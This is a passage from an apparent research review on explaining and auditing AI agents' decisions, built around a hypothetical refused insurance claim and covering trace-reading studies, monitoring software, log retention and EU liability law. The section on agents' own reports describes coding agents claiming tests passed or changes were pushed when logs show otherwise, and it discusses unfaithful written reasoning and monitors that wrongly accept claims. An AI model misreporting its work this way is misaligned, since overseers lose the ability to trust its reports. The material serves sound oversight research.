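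They also consider the right to have personal data erased, but expect it to achieve little with a trained model, since removing one person's data rarely changes the model much. Erasure may be more useful against an agent that keeps notes about a customer. Deleting a note could change how the agent treats her later, though she would first have to learn that the note existed.

A fairly direct answer to Ananny and Crawford's point about power is to give people some power to act on an explanation. If Petrov could make the insurer reopen her claim by showing that it had ignored a document, the line about the unreadable file would help her a great deal. But lawmakers may grant a right to an explanation without that power, as the EU did in Article 86.

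### Explanations between opponents

A company that must explain a decision to someone who may sue over it has little reason to choose the most revealing explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such situations adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation. They show that a company in an adversarial situation can mislead people without writing anything false.

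In one test, researchers applied four explanation methods to a single prediction from a model that used twelve facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. One method gave a lot of weight to age, while another gave the most to capital gains. Neither was simply wrong, because a complicated model has no single true reason to check them against. In another test, explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

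Explanations that tell people what would have changed the result leave a company just as much choice about what to say. Using German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. This is a problem for the EU's Court of Justice, which suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case. A credit agency could truthfully tell her that two more years at the same address would have changed the result, without mentioning another change that would have made her suspect discrimination.

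Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. They also conclude that if society is unwilling to give the company any discretion, it should forbid opaque models for that purpose and require simpler ones. They admit they know of no research on whether simpler models resist manipulation by a company with something to hide.

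Their experiments covered explanations calculated afterwards for single predictions from tables of data. Many questions about an agent's run are less ambiguous. Whether the agent opened the plumber's report, for example, has one correct answer, so the insurer can't choose among many equally good ones. But it can still choose which true facts to put in the letter, and could mention the gradual leak while leaving out the unread report. The argument gives Petrov, or someone acting for her, a good reason to want the trace behind the letter. It counts much more strongly against relying on the agent's written reasoning, since the agent could give several plausible reasons for the same refusal.

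Direct testing is also harder with agents. An examiner can run thousands of invented applicants through a credit model in an afternoon. An agent takes longer to test, may act differently on identical files, and might send real emails or payments unless someone builds a simulated environment for it.

### What the substitutes would need

These critics mostly propose testing, outside review and limits on use. Strict liability and automatic compensation would take more of the work off the victim. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took reasonable care. Petrov wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to show that the refusal was wrong. If she sued the software company or the assessment firm, she would also have to show whose agent caused her loss. Without a record, she might be unable to prove her claim, which is one reason the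 EU's new product liability rules let courts order companies to disclose evidence.

Automatic compensation pays people even if they haven't complained. Some British broadband companies, for instance, credit customers when a repair takes too long. An insurer could pay 100 euros and reopen the file whenever its agent refuses a claim after failing to open a document. With 120 such refusals a year, the payments would total 12,000 euros. Software could detect the failed tool call in the agent's record and make the payment, so hardly anyone would need to read the record. However, the scheme wouldn't help claimants whose documents the agent opened but misjudged, and it would give the insurer a reason to log fewer failures.

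A narrow ban might let agents approve claims but not refuse them, so every unsuccessful claimant would get a human decision without having to request one. In the earlier example, staff would decide the 1,320 claims that the agent refused, or about 25 a week. The ban would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need records of what handlers had opened to tell whether they had decided the claims themselves.

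The case for banning opaque AI systems is stronger where nobody supervises them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds compelling reasons for discouraging opaque systems that act autonomously, but not for rejecting all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Anyone who thinks a refusal without reasons is disrespectful will want explanations even if few people use them. Much of the rest depends on facts about agents that the critics, who wrote mostly about other systems, could not supply.

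The strength of this view depends partly on whether readers who have an agent's trace find mistakes that they would miss with only the result. If trained reviewers rarely do, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism would extend well beyond consumers. It also depends on how closely tests before release predict an agent's failures with real customers. If they predict those failures closely, London's argument would be nearly as persuasive for insurance as for medicine.

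The answer to Bordt and colleagues assumes that companies' logs are complete enough to show what a selective letter leaves out. If companies can omit failed steps unnoticed, they could manipulate the logs in much the same way as the explanation. Edwards and Veale's criticism depends on how many people who receive reasons challenge the decision, and how often they succeed. How well liability and compensation work depends on whether companies respond to the cost by repairing their agents or by making failures harder to detect.

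## Whether readers find an agent's mistakes

Reading an agent's trace protects people only if the reader notices what went wrong. Several research groups tested whether readers do in 2026, mostly by asking people to check an agent's answer to an everyday question. Better displays usually made readers faster and more confident, but did much less to help them catch wrong answers.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

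*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Person and agent together still got one of nine pizza orders wrong, and five of ten lists of tuna appetisers from a recipe site. They did worst at calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, getting ten of twelve answers wrong.

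In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. The failed pizza order is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on traces, because reading the log more carefully wouldn't have exposed the error. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

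Some of these errors were also matters of opinion, and a reader can't reliably catch a mistake until someone has decided what the right answer is. Ticket prices changed from day to day, for example, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the highest.

### A better display and the same misses

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand for finished runs. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

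The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, and readers can miss a badly executed step when the plan is sensible. The plan in Dana Petrov's packet also looks sensible, and a flowchart of it would reassure most people unless it marked the failed step.

The third study built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much. The published averages imply that readers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

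When readers caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. This difference in confidence was the only effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. With nine such intervals, one could easily exclude zero by chance.

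Still, the extra confidence may have come from the green ticks that the new display put beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. An explanation packet could similarly mislead a hurried reader, who might take its valid signatures and matching hashes as signs that the decision is right.

### Checking against the pages the agent used

Another approach takes readers back to the agent's sources. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) analysed 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the twelve steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages that mattered and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted.

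Fourteen people from a research university took part in a test of HANSEL, eight of whom didn't use the agent mode of AI tools. Each person checked eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with links to sources for the other four. Both displays included the full list of the agent's steps. When an answer was wrong, participants had to find and submit the right one. In one task, the agent had looked for a flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a HANSEL user could correct the location on the reopened page.

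People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and they found the work easier with HANSEL. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy, 82% against 75%, was not statistically significant. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

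A tool that selects evidence can also leave out the page with the mistake. HANSEL missed 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. But when the tool selects no pages at all, readers can tell that the answer needs checking. In one run, the agent named a bar near a Philadelphia museum from "domain knowledge" rather than from any page it had visited, so there was no evidence page to show.

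At Petrov's insurer, a claims handler with a similar tool could open the agent's copy of each document. The plumber's report would either fail to open or contradict the refusal, and either would give the handler a reason to stop. This works only if the tool includes documents that the agent tried and failed to read. HANSEL is instructed to discard blocked pages because they contribute nothing to the answer. That is reasonable for finding a flat, but it would remove the plumber's report, the most important entry in Petrov's file.

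### Taking part while the agent works

People may find mistakes more easily if they see each step as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with PISTA, an Excel add-in that pauses whenever the agent changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the reason for it, and can ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative without losing the original.

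In the main evaluation, twelve graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% with the other version, so users' extra involvement barely changed the result.

Readers understood the agent's work better with PISTA. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.4 relevant points with the tool and 2.9 without it. They also found slightly more problems per session (2.1 against 1.8), although that count includes problems the tool pointed out.

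Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews. One participant, for example, said that a result would have been zero if she hadn't gone back to check. The conclusion is credible, but the comparison was with a brief summary, so the study can't show whether a detailed trace would have revealed the same errors afterwards. Another participant said that as she trusted PISTA more, she felt less need to be thorough, which could reduce the benefit.

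Taking part in an agent's run suits someone who works on one spreadsheet for an afternoon, but suits a busy claims handler less well. Petrov and her regulator can't take part at all, so they need a record they can use after the run has finished.

### Diagnosing a fault and suspecting one

The most encouraging result comes from VibeTrace, a tool that shows programmers a coding agent's run as a series of linked cards instead of a long terminal log. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested it in *From Watching to Steering*. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with each display. They answered 95% correctly with the cards and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the cards instead of 100. Both differences were statistically significant.

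But the questions were about what had happened in a run, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone asked which step failed already knows that something did, whereas a claims handler isn't told that there is a fault in the second step of Petrov's file.

The results may differ so much because a good display can help people diagnose a fault they already know about without making them more likely to suspect one. If so, traces will be most useful after a complaint or an alarm, when an engineer or investigator has a specific question to answer.

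| Study | Readers | Comparison | Accuracy | Other gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | Ordinary trace; trace with linked checklist | Caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each | Found errors faster |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 people from a university | Source links; live evidence pages | Corrected 17 of 28 wrong answers; 19 of 28 | Faster, with less effort |
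| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 students and analysts | Summary afterwards; step-by-step control | Met 50% of requirements; 53% | Explained the agent's work better |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 users of coding agents | Terminal log; linked cards | Answered 76% of questions correctly; 95% | Answered in less than half the time |

### How far such small samples carry

The studies with twelve and fourteen participants were too small to show that better displays are useless. Suppose readers catch 54% of wrong answers with an ordinary trace and 64% with a new display. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need roughly 375 judgements of wrong answers for each display, but these studies had 24 and 28. They could have detected an improvement large enough that nearly all readers caught nearly every wrong answer, but they could easily have missed a modest one that would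 matter to an insurer with thousands of claims.

The conditions probably made readers seem better at finding mistakes than they usually are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew a researcher was watching and may have checked more than they normally would. Many participants in the third Magentic-UI study used the browser to do the task themselves, and a busy handler has little time for that. So the earlier assumption that a reviewer might miss half the faulty runs she reads doesn't seem pessimistic.

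### What agents leave out of their own reports

Many people read only an agent's final message, not its trace. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are relative to the sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, each of which the method matched to at most one action, so a typical report couldn't have covered more than about 7% of the actions. The measure also weights every action equally, so omitting a failed test counts the same as omitting a routine look at a folder. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code, so readers can't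 treat an incomplete report as a sign of problems.

The finding about abandoned plans is more worrying. Agents dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. To see how the agents' reports dealt with the dropped steps, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated the share of the report's sequence that matched the plan and subtracted the share that matched the log.

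Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It never runs the tests but reports having done all three steps. The whole report fits the plan, but only two-thirds of it fits the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did.

Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports weren't generally biased towards the plan. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, even after controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report. A report was therefore most likely to mislead when the agent had departed from its plan, which is when a reader most needs an accurate one. The measure is coarse, since reading the wrong file counts the same as reading the right one, and all the sessions involved coding.

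In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push command. The researchers don't claim that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Whether or not they did, a reader needs the log to check the report. If the insurer's agent reports that it reviewed all of Petrov's documents, the handler needs to see the log beside that sentence.

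### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A log can more easily disprove an agent's claim about what it did than its claim about why. Suppose the insurer's agent writes that it gave little weight to the plumber's report because plumbers often exaggerate. If the log shows that the report failed to open, the claim is false. If the report did open, the log would look the same whether or not that was the agent's real reason.

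Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite experiments that found a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of the same problem in highly capable models. Readers should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead to follow up. It can still be useful, as it was for the testers in the Singapore trial of a social assistance agent.

Readers may not have much reasoning to work with. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions had any entry for the model's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that it was a summary of longer reasoning. In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models becoming harder to monitor. If agents write down less of their reasoning, or write it in a form that people can't follow, investigators will have to rely more on logs and repeated tests, which can show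 what an agent did but are less likely to reveal what it was about to do.

### Software as a reader

Software can read every trace, which no human team could do for a large insurer. In the experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues, GPT-5 graded the traces of agents built on other models. It gave each run a yes or no on six criteria, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools, followed its plan and recovered from errors. GPT-5 wasn't given the outcome of the task, and the researchers then compared its grades with whether the agent had completed it.

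The clearest pattern came from fifty simulated airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking, meaning that the agent's information about a booking no longer matched the real booking, in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The flagged problem may not have caused the failures, since difficult bookings could make both more likely.

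The percentages correspond to ten of 19 failed runs and six of 31 successful ones. (The totals elsewhere in the paper are 22 failures and 28 successes, and it is unclear why they differ.) The flags are a good way to decide what to read first, but a company that read only the 16 flagged runs would miss nine of the 19 failures.

The pattern also didn't hold in the second set of tasks, which involved web research. GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 45% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones, but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison is nearly worthless. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs than in failed ones. The researchers suggest that these were minor slips from which the agent could recover. An insurer would therefore have to find out which flags predict failure in its own claims before relying on any of them.

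### Choices the user was never told about

Some of an agent's most important choices don't look like errors. An agent analysing a survey might drop incomplete responses without telling anyone, which could be reasonable but could also change the conclusion. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether language models can find such choices in software projects.

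The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases. In the first, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's description, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered. In the second, they changed each program's behaviour in five ways that the existing tests did not detect. The third used real sessions with coding agents. The researchers cut each session off just before the user objected, and the model had to identify the decision that caused the objection.

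Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were given the plain record of a real session. They pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Grouping the record by activity, so that each request appears with the actions and responses that followed, raised the range to 37% to 61%.

Finding the evidence was also easier than understanding it. Two other language models graded how well the answers described the decision the user needed to check, and the best score was about 0.52 out of 1.

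For three of the models, the average success rate with the plain record fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. Grouping the evidence added about eleven points for the longest sessions, which only partly made up the difference. People most need help with long runs, because few want to read hundreds of steps.

Another limitation is that each real session contains a choice that a user noticed and objected to, whereas a monitor would be most valuable for choices that nobody noticed. The success rate also does not penalize flagging harmless choices. A monitor that flagged twenty decisions in every session might score well, but its users would soon stop reading the warnings.

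### Who checks the software and acts on its warnings

Software that checks an agent's claims can accept too many of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether agents' claims matched the agents' logs, then coded 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 66 of the claims, but the researchers found only 36 supported. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they rejected.

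The researchers then rightly drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 99 claims came from those that simple text matching couldn't settle, so the model would probably do better on ordinary claims. The model also belonged to the same family as most of the agents it judged. Researchers have found that language models can favour their own output, but this study can't show whether this model did.

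A company that wants to use a software reader should therefore have people grade some of the same traces without seeing the software's verdicts. It could also plant known faults, as Sun and colleagues did with their altered programs, and count how many the software finds. It would need to repeat both checks whenever it changed the agent or the software reader. A fixed rule is enough to catch some faults, such as an unopened document, and staff could check that rule in a few minutes.

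Someone also has to act on a warning. Sun and colleagues connected their system to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and applied it to five research tasks. In one, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) mattered more, so the agent asked, and the user chose accuracy. In another, the review revealed that the agent had changed how it randomised an experiment. The agent told the user and restored the original method.

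Software warnings work well when the person who receives them wants the fault corrected. At Petrov's insurer, software could flag the unread report, but the insurer would decide who saw the warning and whether anyone had to respond. The software has no authority of its own, so its warning would help Petrov only if it automatically blocked the refusal or reached someone who could change it.

### Which readers the studies cover

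Most participants in these studies acted as end users checking work done for them. Developers have more relevant expertise, but they may not read traces in full either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. They also cite interviews with seventeen developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

Professional reviewers work differently because they read other people's cases. The financial analysts who tried PISTA knew spreadsheets well, but they were directing an agent through a task, not auditing a colleague's work. None of the user studies described here gave a trace to an affected person, a regulator or an auditor acting in that role, so the studies don't directly test whether the main reader should be the affected person or an outside authority.

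Petrov or an auditor could catch more or fewer errors than the technology employees, who caught about half. Petrov has never seen a trace, but she knows that she sent a plumber's report and would look for it. An auditor might notice a failed tool call at once after reading fifty similar packets, or stop noticing them after five hundred.

### The comparison that is still missing

The four user studies mostly compare one way of presenting a run with another. None compares a trace with the agent's output alone, so they can't show how much readers gain from having a trace. The trial that Raza and colleagues propose would measure this by giving some readers packets, others raw traces and the rest only the agent's output.

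A good version of the trial would give all three groups the same finished runs without telling readers which ones contained a fault. Readers would accept or reject each result before saying what had gone wrong, which would separate suspecting a fault from diagnosing it. Because a reader who rejected every result would catch every mistake, the researchers should also count how many correct results each group rejects.

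The choice of faults would matter as much as the number of readers. Some faults should be visible in the output, such as a refusal that cites the wrong policy, and others only in the trace, such as the unread plumber's report. The trial should also include packets whose summaries misdescribe the run, because testing only accurate summaries would make the packets look better than they would be in practice.

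If each person judged five faulty runs, the earlier estimate of 375 judgements for each format would require 75 readers per format, or 225 in total. More would probably be needed, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Recruiting that many auditors would be difficult, but claims handlers and recent claimants should be easier to find.

The researchers should report confidence separately for readers who accept a faulty result. If packets make those readers more certain without helping them catch more faults, an insurer would do better to give its handlers the list of failed tool calls without the summary.

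## Whether readers can obtain a complete record

The people in those experiments received a trace that was already assembled. In practice, someone has to assemble it first, and several companies may each hold part of it.

### Who holds which part

A company that has to explain an AI system's decision often lacks the evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an analysis published by the privacy association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot attribute this to the way companies build such systems, with each decision coming out of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log what they sent and what came back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may also replace the model, so rerunning the system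 months later may not reproduce the original result.

Jankov and Piernot don't measure how common these gaps are. One could arise at Dana Petrov's insurer, because the record of her refused claim would probably be split among four companies.

| Part of the record | Likely holder | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form, photographs, email with the plumber's report | Insurer (Petrov has copies) | What the agent should have read |
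| The agent's instructions, tool calls and errors | Software company; insurer, if it receives the packet | That the report failed to open |
| Model version, full prompt and output | Software company and model provider | Whether a rerun would use the same model |
| List of photographs examined, size limit | Assessment firm | That its agent skipped two photographs |
| The claims handler's actions | Insurer | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal |

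If the assessment firm's contract with the insurer covers only the answer, "gradual leak, confidence 0.58", the insurer could honestly tell Petrov that it doesn't know how the firm's agent reached that answer.

Better contracts would solve much of this. The insurer could require each supplier to keep its logs for an agreed period and hand them over when a customer disputes a decision. A large insurer can probably get that from a small assessment firm, but a model provider with thousands of business customers may offer only its standard terms. *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance*, an online guide for deployers, recommends writing down what the system logs, where the logs are, how long they are kept and how to produce them on request. An insurer that tried to do this would at least discover, before a customer asked, which records it couldn't obtain.

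### How long the logs last

The EU AI Act has three rules on logs, all limited to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs, and Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

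According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, the provider's duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III categories, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendment postponed Articles 12 and 26 to the same dates. Systems already in use by then may be exempt from these duties, as they may be from Article 86. Home insurance claims are not in Annex III.

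The provider and the deployer each have to keep only the logs "under their control". Suppose a recruiter's agent asks an outside service to check whether an applicant holds a driving licence, and the service confuses her with someone else. The recruiter has the service's answer and the software company may have a copy, but the record of the faulty search is in the service's own logs. Neither article obliges the service to keep those logs unless it is itself the provider or deployer of a high-risk system.

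Six months is also short compared with the time people have to bring a claim. An injured person has three years to sue under the EU's new product liability rules, and an English customer generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. The period for keeping a log probably runs from the day the system creates it, whereas the three years start only when the person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. An applicant rejected in January might learn in September that the agent had overlooked her licence, and the recruiter might have deleted the log in July.

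She could argue that six months is only the minimum, and that a period which ends before most applicants can complain is too short for a system that decides who gets a job. That seems right, but under the Act the deployer is the first to judge what period is suitable, and a deployer that fears complaints has a reason to choose six months. A regulator could resolve this by publishing a retention period for each sector. Companies should also make sure a log isn't deleted once someone disputes the decision.

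Keeping everything for six years would create a privacy risk, because an agent's trace can contain medical letters, bank statements and private messages. A sensible compromise would be to keep the short list of steps, errors and document hashes for as long as people can sue, and to delete the bulky contents earlier if the person has her own copies. Petrov still has the plumber's report, so the insurer could delete its copy and keep the line showing that the agent never opened the report.

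### Getting the record through a court

A person who sues can sometimes force a company to produce its records. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products. It counts software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the previous rules, although a software update that substantially modifies an agent can make it a new product.

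The directive wouldn't help Petrov recover her 8,400 euros. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own. Water damaged Petrov's kitchen, but the insurer's agent caused her only financial loss. Rejected borrowers and job applicants usually have the same problem, so the directive's strong rules on evidence don't help most of the people entitled to an explanation under Article 86. They have to rely on the GDPR and the ordinary procedure of their national courts.

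Suppose instead that an agent controlling Petrov's heating had turned it off during a frost, and the pipe had frozen and burst. She could sue the company that made the agent. She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as photographs of the pipe, the temperature that night and a message on her phone that the heating was off. She wouldn't need the agent's log at this stage. The court would then have to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it had, as far as was necessary and proportionate. The company could in turn ask for evidence from her, such as the settings on her phone.

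The order can require the company to create documents by compiling what it already holds. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, written about the German draft, mentions design records, test materials and product-monitoring data. The court can also require the evidence to be easy to understand if the cost and effort are proportionate. A company that would have sent 400 pages of tool calls might have to supply a one-page timeline of every command to the heating, with the original entries attached. That would suit Petrov much better than the raw log or a summary she couldn't check.

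If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. Petrov still has to prove her damage and show that the defect caused it, but the court also presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect. A frozen pipe is fairly typical of a heating control that shuts down in winter. The company can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that a power cut had stopped the boiler.

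This gives the company a real incentive to produce the log, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to notice that an entry is missing. If the company hands over a long log without the entry in which the agent dismissed a frost warning, Petrov has to persuade the court that such an entry existed. Second, the duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that had already deleted the log on its normal schedule could argue that it had nothing to disclose.

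Two other presumptions might then help her. A court must presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. That could make Article 12 of the AI Act more effective once it applies. But this presumption would not obviously cover a company that installed the equipment and deleted the logs after seven months.

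The directive's rules on who pays may matter more than those on disclosure. The maker of the finished product is liable for a faulty component it built in, and the component's maker can be liable too. If the heating agent used another company's language model, Petrov could claim the full amount from the heating company without finding out whose part had failed. The two companies could then argue over the logs between themselves.

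### Before a lawsuit, and from other companies

The directive doesn't give anyone a right to evidence before suing, and national law determines whether courts can order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit. Germany debated both questions. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises an April 2026 hearing at which the federation of German consumer organisations asked for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one. He expected companies to show their evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless cases, since a court could order them to disclose it later anyway.

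Wagner's argument is persuasive when the log clears the company. A company whose log shows that its agent ignored a frost warning has less reason to volunteer the log, and may hope that Petrov won't risk the cost of a lawsuit over a kitchen floor. Petrov can't tell which kind of company she is dealing with until she sues.

The German parliament extended disclosure to third parties, though it did not create a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can now order disclosure from suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities. This is useful in cases about agents because much of the evidence is held outside the company that the claimant sues. But third parties may refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and although a court can penalise an unjustified refusal, it does not presume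 a defect as a result. A claimant who thinks the model was faulty may therefore do better to sue its provider too, because a defendant that withholds evidence does face that presumption.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, which had a draft, published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four.

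Reed Smith notes that the proposed Finnish and Swedish laws use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier for claimants to obtain. The directive doesn't expressly allow states to vary this threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

### What a signature proves

Once a reader has a record, she needs to know whether to trust it. If a packet passes the signature and hash checks in the release gate that Raza and colleagues propose, she knows that someone with the signing key approved this exact packet and that nobody has altered it since. In a dispute, this prevents the insurer from quietly changing 0.58 to 0.85 after Petrov complains.

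Neither check establishes that the record was true, complete or fairly chosen. Suppose the insurer's software drops failed tool calls to save space before it stores the trace. The stored trace still shows the claim form, the assessment and the refusal, but not the line about the plumber's report. The packet passes anyway, because the hash matches the shortened trace and both signatures are valid. A signature also wouldn't reveal that an insurer had picked its 200 most flattering packets out of 5,000 for an inspector, since all 200 would be authentic.

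The insurer also holds its own signing key. It could rewrite a whole trace next year and sign the new version with the old date. To prevent this, companies can link the entries in a log. The software calculates a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of all earlier entries. If someone removes the third of ten entries, the fourth hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The insurer could recalculate them all, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body each evening. After that, it can't change the day's log without producing a final hash that differs from the one the outside body holds.

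This protects events that entered the log, but not those that the software never recorded. The best way to find missing events is to compare different companies' records. If the assessment firm logged a request from the insurer's agent at 14:01 and the insurer's trace has no such request, one of the two logs is wrong. Splitting the evidence between companies makes it harder for Petrov to get an explanation, but it also makes records harder to falsify, because the insurer would need the assessment firm to falsify its log in the same way. An inspector can also check the number of packets. An insurer that sent 1,320 refusal letters should have 1,320 matching packets, and the inspector should choose which ones to read.

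### Who should keep the record

The insurer, as deployer, is the obvious custodian of the log because it has the customer's file and can connect the agent's run to the letter that went out. But it is also the company Petrov would sue, so it might prefer a missing log to a damaging one.

The provider has less to gain from hiding the insurer's mistakes, and it may hold the traces of many customers, which would help it find a fault they share. But if the fault is in its own software, it has the same conflict of interest. It may also lack the email that proves Petrov sent the report. If the insurer changes provider, its old traces may stay with a company it no longer pays.

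An independent body, such as a regulator or an industry-funded trustee, would have no stake in the result. But it would have to protect an enormous collection of sensitive documents from thieves for years, and it would receive only what the companies sent.

It seems better to leave the contents with the companies and deposit only the hashes with an outside body. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for 5,000 claims would take up 160 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The outside body couldn't read any claims and would hold little worth stealing. It couldn't restore a deleted trace, but it could confirm that the trace had existed, and a court could then ask the insurer what happened to it.

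### Reasons to withhold part of it

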